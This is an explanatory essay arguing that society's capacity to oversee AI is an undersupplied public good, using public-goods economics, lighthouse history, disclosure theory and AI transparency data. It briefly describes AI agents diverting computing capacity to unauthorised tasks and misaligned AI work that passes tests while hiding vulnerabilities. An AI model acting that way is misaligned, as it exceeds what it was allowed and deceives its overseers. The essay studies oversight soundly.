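# Collective human oversight of AI as an undersupplied public good

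## Collective oversight capacity and the argument that too little is supplied

Collective oversight capacity is a society's ability to understand what AI-driven systems are doing, judge it, and change it when it goes wrong. It includes outside experts who can test an AI model, records that let a regulator trace a decision, statistics on the work that firms have handed to machines, and courts and legislatures able to act on what people find. Economists have long held that markets supply too few public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. If collective oversight capacity is a public good, a society that depends on AI could have less of it than its members would think worth the money.

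Much research on AI safety concerns the relation between one AI system and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose that every AI system had intent alignment, meaning that it tried to do what its principal wanted, and that every bank in a country used such systems to run its lending. Each bank would have reason to check that its own borrowers repay, but little reason to find out whether the systems together had stopped lending to some region or were all relying on the same mistaken forecast of house prices. To find and correct such problems, someone would have to collect records from every bank, hire people able to read them, and have the authority to order changes. Borrowers, depositors and the banks themselves would benefit if someone did this, but each would benefit more if someone else paid for it.

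David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a present-day example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. People may regret the time they spend watching short online videos. The videos' makers know they are producing clickbait, but a maker who switches to longer educational material loses viewers. Giving every maker a faithful AI assistant would not change that market's incentives.

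### Capacity, oversight carried out, and the amount needed

Writers use "oversight" for both an ability and its exercise. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene in the operation of complex systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability from its exercise when discussing the research and engineering by which companies build new AI systems. In that paper, people have oversight of this process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve this, which consists of enough expertise to understand the process and the labour and monitoring tools to control it. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process requires,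 and the oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight people actually achieve.

Capacity does not appear in that subtraction. A company may have able reviewers and good monitoring tools and still skip reviews to save money or through negligence. The quantities can also move together. Automation might increase capacity by freeing researchers to spend more time on review, but increase demand faster because automated researchers produce so much more code and run so many more experiments.

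For one company's research, management decides how much review it wants and pays for it. Even in that case, Chan and colleagues decline to say how much oversight is enough, because people weigh safety against speed and cost differently; they look only at changes in demand. A society has no management to decide how much oversight it wants, and its members disagree about what AI-run lending or welfare administration ought to achieve. The definition of collective oversight capacity therefore includes judging as well as understanding and changing. The means of oversight are also scattered. Firms hold the records, AI companies have much of the expertise, and legislatures and courts have the authority to order changes.

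A company's control over its own work can even increase while society's control over that work declines. Chan and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If a laboratory comes to need far fewer human researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities may pass to a handful of people with few checks on them. Those people might understand perfectly well what they are doing, while everyone else would understand less.

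*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a related concept, effective human agency, which means people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The word "practical" matters because legal authority can exist without capacity, as when a regulator has the right to see a bank's records but no staff who can read them. The paper also points out that people may hand over decisions one at a time, each for good reasons, and so weaken the institutions that would have let them reverse those decisions.

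### How human participation has kept institutions responsive

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a society could lose control of its institutions without any AI system disobeying anyone. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, despite their failures, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. The unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

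The state is their clearest case. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs those citizens to be productive, which gives it a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Its soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders, and its officials have some discretion in applying the rules. A government that gets its income from oil instead (political scientists call this a rentier state) depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. The economy also depends on people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so human abilities drive most of supply and human wishes drive most of demand.

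Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces people in these roles, both their deliberate and their unintended influence weaken. For example, a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. Where an institution already rewards harmful results, capable AI systems will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. These problems also spread, because firms can turn profits into political influence, and a state that supports displaced workers gains leverage over people who depend on its payments. Competition speeds this up, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of human influence over economies, states and culture "gradual disempowerment". It can happen without a sudden takeover, and they think it could become permanent and could end in catastrophe.

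They support this with historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, but offer little measurement of what AI has done to institutions so far. The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but oil states differ from tax-funded states in many other ways. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back, and the conflict would alter the course of events. This is a fair criticism of how confidently Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate, but it does less to weaken the case for oversight, because people who mobilise without being able to see what is going on may well attack the wrong thing. One of Jedlička's own examples is the bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing cause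 it to fail.

The argument about undersupply requires only that people working inside institutions used to notice and correct problems, and that they will do less of this as AI takes over their jobs. It doesn't depend on Kulveit and colleagues' stronger claims about catastrophe and permanence. They want someone to track the loss, using indicators such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised spending by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Someone would have to pay for those indicators, which raises an economic question.

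### Public goods and Samuelson's condition

A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A good is rival to the degree that one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable to the degree that its owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. A grain of rice is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a streetlight as an example of a good that is neither. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her doing so takes nothing from him. These classifications can change with law and technology. Broadcasters, for example, once had no easy way to keep anyone from tuning in to the radio, and now they do. An audit of a bank's lending system is excludable while the auditor sells it privately, but not once a newspaper prints it.

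An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The usual examples are a factory's smoke, which harms its neighbours, and a honey producer's bees, which pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Anyone who pays for a public good also benefits others, who can then free-ride by enjoying the good without helping to pay for it. Suppose Bob and Sally would each get 100 from a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same holds for her, so neither pays and both get nothing.

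How much of a public good should there be? Paul Samuelson answered this in 1954, in a paper of two and a half pages. For an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the benefit of one more loaf with its price. Many people use the same unit of a public good at once, so the right comparison adds up what that unit is worth to all of them. Society should go on supplying the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

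MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, n is the number of people, and MC is what that unit costs.

A programme that monitors AI systems across an industry might cost 500 and bring each of 1,000 firms a benefit of 2. The total benefit would be 2,000, four times the cost, but a firm that bought the programme alone would pay 500 to gain 2. If all the firms split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 and have a net gain of 1.5. However, any one firm could refuse to pay and still get the full 2, provided the others still paid.

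The condition also determines how large the programme should be. Suppose the firms can extend it in steps that cost 500 each. The first step is worth 2 to each firm, and each later step is worth half as much as the one before. Summed over the firms, the first four steps are worth 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250. The firms should stop after the third, where the summed benefit equals the cost. Acting separately, they would not buy even the first step, because a firm would pay 500 for a benefit to itself of 2.

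The example simply stipulates that each firm values monitoring at 2. In practice someone has to find this out, and Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's work on public goods, shows how seriously Samuelson took the difficulty. A firm that expects to pay according to its answer will understate what monitoring is worth to it, in the hope that others will carry the cost. Samuelson concluded that the best level of supply exists, that neither markets nor voluntary contributions can be relied on to locate it, and he offered no working alternative. (A firm may also put a negative value on monitoring that exposes its own conduct, and the sum has to include that as well.)

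The economist Stephen Enke raised a second objection, that most of what governments provide does not fit the definition. One person's use of a highway or a hospital leaves less for others. Samuelson conceded that many real cases are blends of public and private goods but denied that this made them private. For the same reason, the argument about AI should claim only that oversight capacity is largely a public good.

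### The argument

With these concepts in hand, the argument has five premises.

1. Collective oversight capacity is largely a public good.
2. The private return to building it (what the person who pays gains) falls short of the social return (what everyone together gains).
3. Much of it used to come unpaid from human work, and automation removes that work.
4. Citizens, volunteers and large stakeholders will not replace what automation removes.
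5. Cheap AI analysis will not replace it either.

Therefore society will have too little collective oversight capacity unless institutions supply it.

"Too little" means less than Samuelson's condition calls for, which may still be a fair amount. The first two premises describe a weakness that would exist at any time, even without AI. The premise about human work explains why the shortage should grow now. As long as loan officers and junior analysts caught errors as part of their jobs, a society could get by without buying much oversight separately.

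Premises 4 and 5 are included because there are two cases in which a single firm in the monitoring example would buy the first step on its own. One very large firm might value the programme at 600, and the other 999 would then benefit for free. Or AI might cut the cost of each step from 500 to 1, which would make the first step worth buying for an ordinary firm. Neither case fully removes the undersupply. At a cost of 1, a firm considering only its own gain would stop after the second step, although the summed benefits would justify eleven.

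Each premise has its own literature. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes nearest to stating the whole argument, since its model bears on every premise except the fourth. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes the case about public goods and private returns for one component of oversight capacity, the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) used to compare AI models. Benchmarks become less useful as models master the easier questions, and replacements need scarce experts to write them. In the paper's model, a private producer captures only a fraction α of the value that a valid benchmark creates for everyone, and therefore invests less than would be best for society. This result follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1. The size of the shortfall depends on the value of α, which is an empirical question.

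*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) complicates the second premise. In its model, firms' AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, and total diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each firm takes that chance as given, which is the externality the argument requires. But more verification, meaning checks that an agent did the intended work, does not necessarily help. When all firms verify more, they get more useful work out of their AI and compete harder for labour. The resulting rise in wages makes useful AI work less profitable, which restores part of the incentive to divert capacity. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare, but the shared risk alone does not establish that owners spend too little on verification.

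The premise about human work comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will bypass it, and that each time they do, they become less able to exercise it. Chan and colleagues give reasons both to accept and to doubt the premise. Researchers who no longer work hands-on may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, but AI systems also leave logs and other traces that can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

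The argument about citizens and volunteers draws on the economics of free-riding and on studies of how much voters bother to learn. Duvenaud expects that people without jobs would have plenty of time for public affairs, but that many would spend it lobbying for larger state payments to their own group, which is a poor substitute for overseeing the system as a whole.

The last premise is the one that events could most easily undermine. Duvenaud, who shares the worry about disempowerment, calls good advice from faithful AI systems the biggest reason for hope, but he sees two obstacles. First, people may all foresee a bad outcome and still fail to coordinate against it, as happened before the First World War. Second, governments may keep the most obedient systems for themselves and allow citizens only restricted ones. This second obstacle is relevant to a continuing dispute over whether personal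 AI representatives could bargain and keep watch on people's behalf.

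## Which parts of oversight capacity are public goods

Oversight capacity includes things as economically different as a published test method and an inspector's working day, though the argument's first premise treats it as one thing. Economists usually sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good that is both, like the grain of rice, is a private good. A streaming service is excludable but not rival, since one more viewer takes nothing from the others, which makes it a club good. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) classes knowledge as a public good, along with national defence and street lighting. The table sorts the components of oversight capacity, and the result of that capacity, by rivalry and excludability.

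| Component | Does one use leave less for others? | Can someone keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods, findings and incident records | No, although test questions wear out | No, once they are public | Public |
| Access to models, logs and staff | Hardly, for models and logs; yes, for staff time | Yes, the developer or operator decides | Mostly club |
| Hours of skilled reviewers | Yes | Yes | Private |
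| Authority and means to correct a system | Legal authority, no; inspectors' and courts' time, yes | Yes, the law decides who may use them | Mixed |
| General competence of the population | No, for the benefit of living among competent people | Hardly | Mostly public |
| Result: systems that someone has checked and corrected | No | Hardly | Public |

General competence is in the table because ordinary people notice faults too. A borrower who understands that a bank's system has misread her income, and complains well enough to get the system fixed, helps the next borrower with the same kind of income. Her education also benefits her, so she has some reason to pay for it, but not for the benefit to other borrowers.

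### Knowledge, expert time and access

A regulator in Nairobi can use a testing method that a laboratory in London has published, and the laboratory can still use it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that too little exploratory AI safety research will be done, because whoever does it pays the whole cost upfront while much of the benefit goes to others. This problem is worse for incident databases, which record harms and near misses, because a company that reports a near miss reveals its own failure and its competitors learn from it for free.

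Benchmarks are harder to classify. Esposito and Zhang treat them as public goods, but in their model a question's power to tell the best AI models apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how familiar the question has become to developers or their models, for instance because it turned up in training data. A question with a z of 0.6 has lost 60% of its power. Publishing questions raises z, so the public gets trustworthy scores only if someone withholds the questions. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how experts write them, who picks the experts and when old questions are retired.

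Experts who write replacement benchmark questions have to know both a field, such as clinical medicine, and the ways AI systems fail in it. Esposito and Zhang have pay data on over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals from micro1, a platform that hires them to train and evaluate AI. On average they earned roughly 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that expert judgement is scarce and that buyers compete for it, as they would for any private good. The evidence is weaker for benchmarks, because the platform's tasks include much besides writing test questions, and pay does not measure a good question's value to society.

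Access raises a different problem, because the party being examined often controls it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control of an evaluation's design (what to test and how to score it) from control of its infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to the models). They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises run by an international network of AI safety institutes, most of which are government bodies that test AI models. African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. Two teams controlled both and reached high independence. One of them, SAfriSenti in South Africa, used university hardware and some rented computing with no external funding, so independence need not be expensive.

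In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record does not show it running any models. The lead institutes built the automated scoring, which was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either, which suggests that national income is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether either country chose its role. They also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so independence is linked to infrastructure partly by definition. Even so, an evaluator who knows from publicly available methods which test to run may be unable to run it because a developer refuses or withdraws access.

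### Private inputs and shared results

Policing has the same mixture. An officer's time is rival, because an hour spent on one street cannot be spent on another, and a shop can hire a guard who protects only that shop. But if burglars give up because the police are good at catching them, the deterrence protects every household, including those that pay no tax.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient mainly helps that patient, and the hospital has good reason to pay for this. Someone else may monitor the tool over thousands of scans, notice that its accuracy is slipping, and have it retrained. Other hospitals that use the same tool then benefit, whether or not they paid for any monitoring. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer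 can intervene only with enough understanding to see a problem and enough control to act on it. A shortage of one private input, such as the overseer's understanding, can therefore prevent the shared benefit even when the others are plentiful.

Many of the people who benefit from checks on AI systems are not customers of anyone involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The people depicted gain if someone finds and fixes the fault, but they never bought the system and have no contract through which to pay for a check.

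The results of oversight and published knowledge about it are public goods, but the other inputs mostly are not. Markets can easily price an hour of a reviewer's time, but it is much harder to find a buyer for that hour when it is spent on a fault whose correction would help thousands of strangers.

### The lighthouse

Excludability can be hard to judge by reasoning alone, as economists found with lighthouses. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for profit, because nobody could make passing ships pay, and Samuelson's textbook used the same example. Ronald Coase examined the history in *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) and found that private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in England and Wales in 1820. A would-be builder gathered signatures from shipowners who said they would pay, then obtained a patent from the Crown to build the lighthouse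 and levy a toll, which agents collected in port. Lighthouses could be very profitable. When Parliament put all English lighthouses under Trinity House, the old seamen's guild that already ran many of them, buying out the Skerries lighthouse alone cost £445,000.

Coase concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of something only government can provide. He said the government only established and enforced property rights. Critics replied that this was a large role. Van Zandt (1993) argued in *Lessons of the Lighthouse* that the government did substantially more for lighthouse owners than for providers of other goods. Candela and Geloso (2018) review the later research in *The lightship in economics*. They report that the Crown set the dues, required shipowners to pay them, and enforced payment with fines and prison where necessary. Even then, collection was laborious.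 In *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021) describe agents who used a ship's origin and destination to work out which lights it must have passed, and who usually kept 5 to 20% of the money.

Candela and Geloso themselves think private supply could go further than this. Their example is a lightship, a moored vessel carrying lanterns, that two entrepreneurs anchored at the Nore in the Thames estuary in 1731. The owners had a patent on the invention but no power to make anyone pay. They raised subscriptions in advance and collected voluntary fees at port until Trinity House, which claimed the exclusive right to charge for coastal lights, stopped them. Candela and Geloso estimate potential revenue at £675 a year in 1832 money and running costs at no more than £345, but they calculated the revenue from advertised rates and did not have the owners'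 accounts. The case is therefore better evidence that merchants would pay something voluntarily than that the lightship made a profit.

Technology also affected whether lighthouse owners could charge ships. Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020) reports research on this by the historian Theresa Levitt. The early private lights mostly burned candles or coal and were visible for about five miles, so they were useful mainly near harbours, where owners could charge arriving ships. Better mirrors and lenses let later lights serve long stretches of empty coast, where it was much harder to charge passing ships.

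Private lighthouses were possible, then, because ships needed to enter a port, where someone could demand payment. Some oversight can be funded in a similar way, because a firm that needs a licence, or a certificate to reassure its customers, will pay for an audit. But if every bank's AI system stopped lending in a town, nothing would require the residents to pay for an audit, and an auditor who discovered the problem would have nobody to charge.

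### How contributions combine

The usual theory assumes that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that they often combine in other ways, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on everyone's total work, contributions add up. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the smallest contribution matters (the weakest-link case). If a city has several walls and only the highest one counts, only the largest contribution matters (the best-shot case).

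The benefit of an incident database is close to the sum of its reports, since each one makes a pattern easier to see. A payment network shared by many banks would be a weakest-link problem, because one bank's unchecked AI agents could bring the whole network down. Finding a way to detect a hidden fault in a widely used model is a best-shot problem, because one working method is enough for everybody and the second-best adds little.

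Suppose there are ten identical firms, a unit of oversight effort costs 1, and when effort is at X, one more unit is worth 10/X to each firm. A firm on its own would stop at 10 units. If the firms' efforts add up and all of them benefit from the total, another unit is worth 100/X to the ten firms together, so the best total for the group is 100. But once the total reaches 10, no firm has a private reason to add more. With 100 firms, the best total would be 1,000 and the actual total would still be 10.

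In the weakest-link case, raising the common level by one unit takes a unit from every firm. The ten firms together gain 100/X and pay 10, so the right level is 10 units each. A firm that expects the others to do 10 will also choose 10, which removes the undersupply. But if one firm does only 3, the others have no reason to do more, so the whole group can settle at a low level. Real firms also differ, and the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Varian shows that when costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs of effort.

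Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worst in the best-shot case. In Varian's simpler model, where every unit of effort costs the same, best-shot goods and sums are equally undersupplied because one party does all the work in both. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as Hirshleifer had predicted. Shortages are therefore most likely in new methods and difficult investigations, which one capable group could provide for everyone. Firms that depend on one another's routine checks have more reason to do their share.

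The remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When efforts add up, Varian finds that the right amount of effort results from fining whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. This does not always work in the weakest-link case, so a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it.

### Firms that lose, and surveillance

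Oversight can be a public good even though it harms some of the firms it examines. A lender, for example, may have to pay compensation if an audit finds that its system has been turning away good borrowers. A public good has to be non-rivalrous and non-excludable, but it does not have to benefit everyone.

The losses still count in Samuelson's sum, and they can change how many steps are justified. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 firms in the earlier monitoring example would lose 10 each from the first step instead of gaining 2, and that their losses, like the other firms' gains, halve with each further step. The first step is then worth 800 in total, which is still more than its cost of 500. The second is worth only 400, so the programme should have one step instead of three.

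Firms that expect to lose from oversight may actively resist it as well as withhold their money, which would make the expected shortage worse. Varian models a defender who wants a system to work and an attacker who wants it to fail, each of whom can spend effort. If the attacker has less to gain than the defender, relative to their costs, it gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has more to gain, the defender must make the greatest effort it can while the attacker keeps attacking. A firm facing a large compensation bill has a concentrated interest in weak oversight, whereas the people it has harmed may each have lost very little. Esposito and Zhang describe a less open form of resistance, in which AI companies influence which questions go into a benchmark so that it favours their own models. Companies have more reason to do this when more depends on the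 scores.

The objection about surveillance is more serious. The logs that let a regulator trace why a bank refused a loan also contain the borrower's income and spending, and states have often used information about their citizens to control them. More access and more authority are therefore not always better, even when they are free. The objection applies much less to published methods and findings, since a test for bias in a lending system need not reveal anything about a particular borrower. Much oversight can also use aggregate data. Gaube and colleagues mention checking whether an AI system is fair to different groups across many decisions, without judging each decision separately.

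Some investigations need individual records. Excludability is useful in these cases because the law can restrict who reads the records and for what purpose. Somebody then has to check that the investigators keep to those limits, and most of the people these checks protect will not pay for them.

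## Private and social returns to making AI operations legible to outsiders

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans loses money on every good borrower it rejects, so it will pay for logs that its engineers can read to find out why the system turns people down. A regulator, a rejected borrower or another bank running the same system also needs to be allowed to see the logs and to be told what the entries mean.

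Suppose keeping such records and explaining them costs the bank 5 a year, saves it 3 by exposing its own mistakes, and saves other people 20. Together, the savings exceed the cost by 18, but the bank would lose 2, so it declines.

The bank can often buy only part of the package. If internal logs cost 2 and bring the whole saving of 3, the bank buys them and gains 1. Making the logs usable by outsiders would cost the remaining 3 and benefit only other people, so the bank stops at the logs, and society gains 1 instead of 18. A company can therefore have excellent internal monitoring and still be opaque to everyone else.

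This example assumes that nobody rewards the bank for being open. But borrowers and investors might prefer a bank whose systems they can inspect. If that preference were worth more than 3 to the bank, it would publish its records even if no law required it.

### When silence counts as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that such rewards could lead nearly every seller to disclose. Suppose that the quality of AI systems ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay what they expect a system to be worth. A seller can prove its system's quality at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If every seller says nothing, buyers expect 50 and pay 50. Sellers with systems above 50 can get more by disclosing. Once they do, buyers realise that a silent seller's system is between 0 and 50, and they pay 25 for it. Sellers above 25 then disclose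 too, which lowers the price of a silent seller's system to 12.5. This continues until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked for AI companies, premise 2 would be hard to defend.

Disclosure usually costs something, though. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay for the quality they expect, and disclosure costs 10. A seller at 20 nets 10 by disclosing, which equals the average quality of the sellers below it, so the bottom fifth stay silent. If half of the buyers cannot understand disclosures and pay the same regardless, disclosure must raise the price the other half pay by twice as much to cover its cost, and the silent share rises to two fifths.

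Disclosure can give rivals useful information and plaintiffs evidence to use in court. A good company may have the most to hide from its rivals. If so, its silence is no longer a sign of poor quality, and buyers will penalise silence less. Buyers also have no reason to penalise silence unless they believe the company has the information. A company that has never measured its system's error rate can truthfully say it has nothing to report, which gives companies a reason not to measure it.

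The most serious limit of unravelling for oversight is that it leads companies to disclose only what buyers care about. If customers don't care that a company's model produces fake intimate images, the company loses nothing by not disclosing it.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far unravelling has gone among companies that build foundation models, the large AI models on which many other products run. This edition of the annual index scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much data it trained its main model on.

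| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven reports by companies, six compiled by the researchers |

If unravelling were complete, every company would score near 100. In 2025 IBM scored 95, but Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies in the middle want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one.

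The fall in the mean score from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it looks, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The earlier rise is also doubtful, because 2024 was the first year companies could add new information in their own reports. There are more direct signs of retreat. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

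Some of the pattern fits the theory well. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and can employ people to read technical documents, whereas few consumers could use a description of training data. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on four such companies, one of which (Amazon) scored 39.

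The subjects on which companies stay silent are also consistent with a gap between private and social returns. Twelve of the 13 companies publish tests of what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Only four publish the results of pre-release risk tests when they release a model, and Wan and colleagues point out that such results can expose a company to lawsuits. On average, companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, and 29% for information on the models' impact. Someone studying AI's effects across an economy would need the usage and impact information.

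Wan and colleagues put more weight on each company's own choices than on incentives common to the industry. IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none, so nothing about the industry makes openness impossible. But companies do not all risk the same amount by being open. IBM puts the whole cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have far more to lose by explaining how it built its model. The developers of the models that probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

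When companies do not assemble the information, outsiders have to do it. The 2025 Index took its researchers a year. Two researchers at the non-profit Partnership on AI went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for a later review of how 13 providers document the effects of their models (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

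Disclosure helps only if somebody can afford to check what the system did. Catalini and colleagues built their model around this cost. They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs:

Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power, which the fuller version of the model multiplies by the stock of recorded knowledge. The wage is w, and t is the time before a mistake in the task is discovered, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. S is the experience that human experts have built up. A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it is below the wage, and can afford to verify the task when the cost of verifying it is below a verification budget, B. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

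Suppose the time before a task's mistakes appear is spread evenly from 0 to 10 years at every level of difficulty, and the budget covers checking tasks whose mistakes appear within 4 years. People can then afford to check 40% of tasks. If AI can do half of all tasks cheaply, firms automate that half, which includes 20% of all tasks that people can afford to check and 30% that they can't. Once AI can do every task cheaply, those shares double to 40% and 60%. If human experience then halves, perhaps because automation has removed the junior jobs where people gained it, the budget covers only tasks whose mistakes appear within 2 years, and the share people can't afford to check rises to 80%.

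Unverified work does harm only to the extent that AI systems depart from what people intended. Catalini and colleagues therefore write the harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

Suppose 100 units of AI labour are in use, 40 of them are verifiable, and alignment is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 60 units that can't be verified, a tenth are misaligned, which leaves 6 units of bad work. This is called a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks like good work when it arrives. One example is software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability.

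A firm can profit from using AI unchecked even when society loses. Suppose that automating a task saves the firm 10, that verification would cost 8, and that unchecked mistakes would cause an expected loss of 20, which verification would prevent. If the firm bears only 3 of that loss, it gains 7 by deploying the AI unchecked and 2 by deploying it with checks. It therefore skips the checks, and society as a whole is 10 worse off than if the firm had not automated the task.

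Catalini and colleagues prove that as computing power grows, AI eventually becomes the cheaper way to do every task, and that the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks people can afford to check. Both results follow in a few lines from the cost formulas, so they depend heavily on the assumptions behind those formulas. Computing power lowers the cost of automating but does not appear in the human cost of verifying. Catalini and colleagues do consider using AI to check AI, but warn that the two systems may share blind spots. The formula also counts the whole wait for an outcome as a cost, because whoever approves the work remains liable until then. An expert who can judge a ten-year project in an afternoon therefore still faces ten years' worth of cost, unless experience shortens the wait. The core model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as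 given.

The claim that unverified deployment is privately rational also depends on the assumption that firms escape part of the losses they cause. In the example above, a firm liable for the full loss of 20 would lose 10 by deploying without verification, so it would pay for verification instead. The size of the externality therefore depends on liability law and insurance as well as technology. The assumption that firms escape some losses is reasonable for many AI systems, but the model does not estimate how much they escape.

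Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure and "ground truth", meaning reliable records of what was correct and how things turned out, as public goods. An incident registry or an archive of audited results could be valuable because it helps people recognise a failure sooner, which shortens t in their formula for everyone who can consult it. Yet they also advise companies to build up ground truth as a competitive advantage, which gives companies a reason not to publish it. In their model, publishing records of experts' corrections would also lower the cost of automating, because those records are good training data.

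### Paying people to stay alert

A firm may have trouble paying people to check AI output carefully, even when it would receive all the benefit. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of their finding, a person who checks output that is almost always right rarely finds an error, so the pay needed to keep that person attentive rises sharply as the AI improves.

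Suppose a reviewer catches every error when she checks a document properly, which takes effort she values at $1. Her employer cannot observe her effort, so it pays her for each document that turns out to be correct. If the AI gets one document in ten wrong, checking raises her chance of payment by ten percentage points, so she needs $10 per correct document to make it worthwhile. At one error in a hundred, she needs $100. If each error costs the employer $5,000, a check prevents an expected loss of $500 for $10 at the higher error rate, but only $50 for $100 at the lower rate. The employer therefore gives up on review at the lower rate, even though $1 of effort would have saved it $50 on average.

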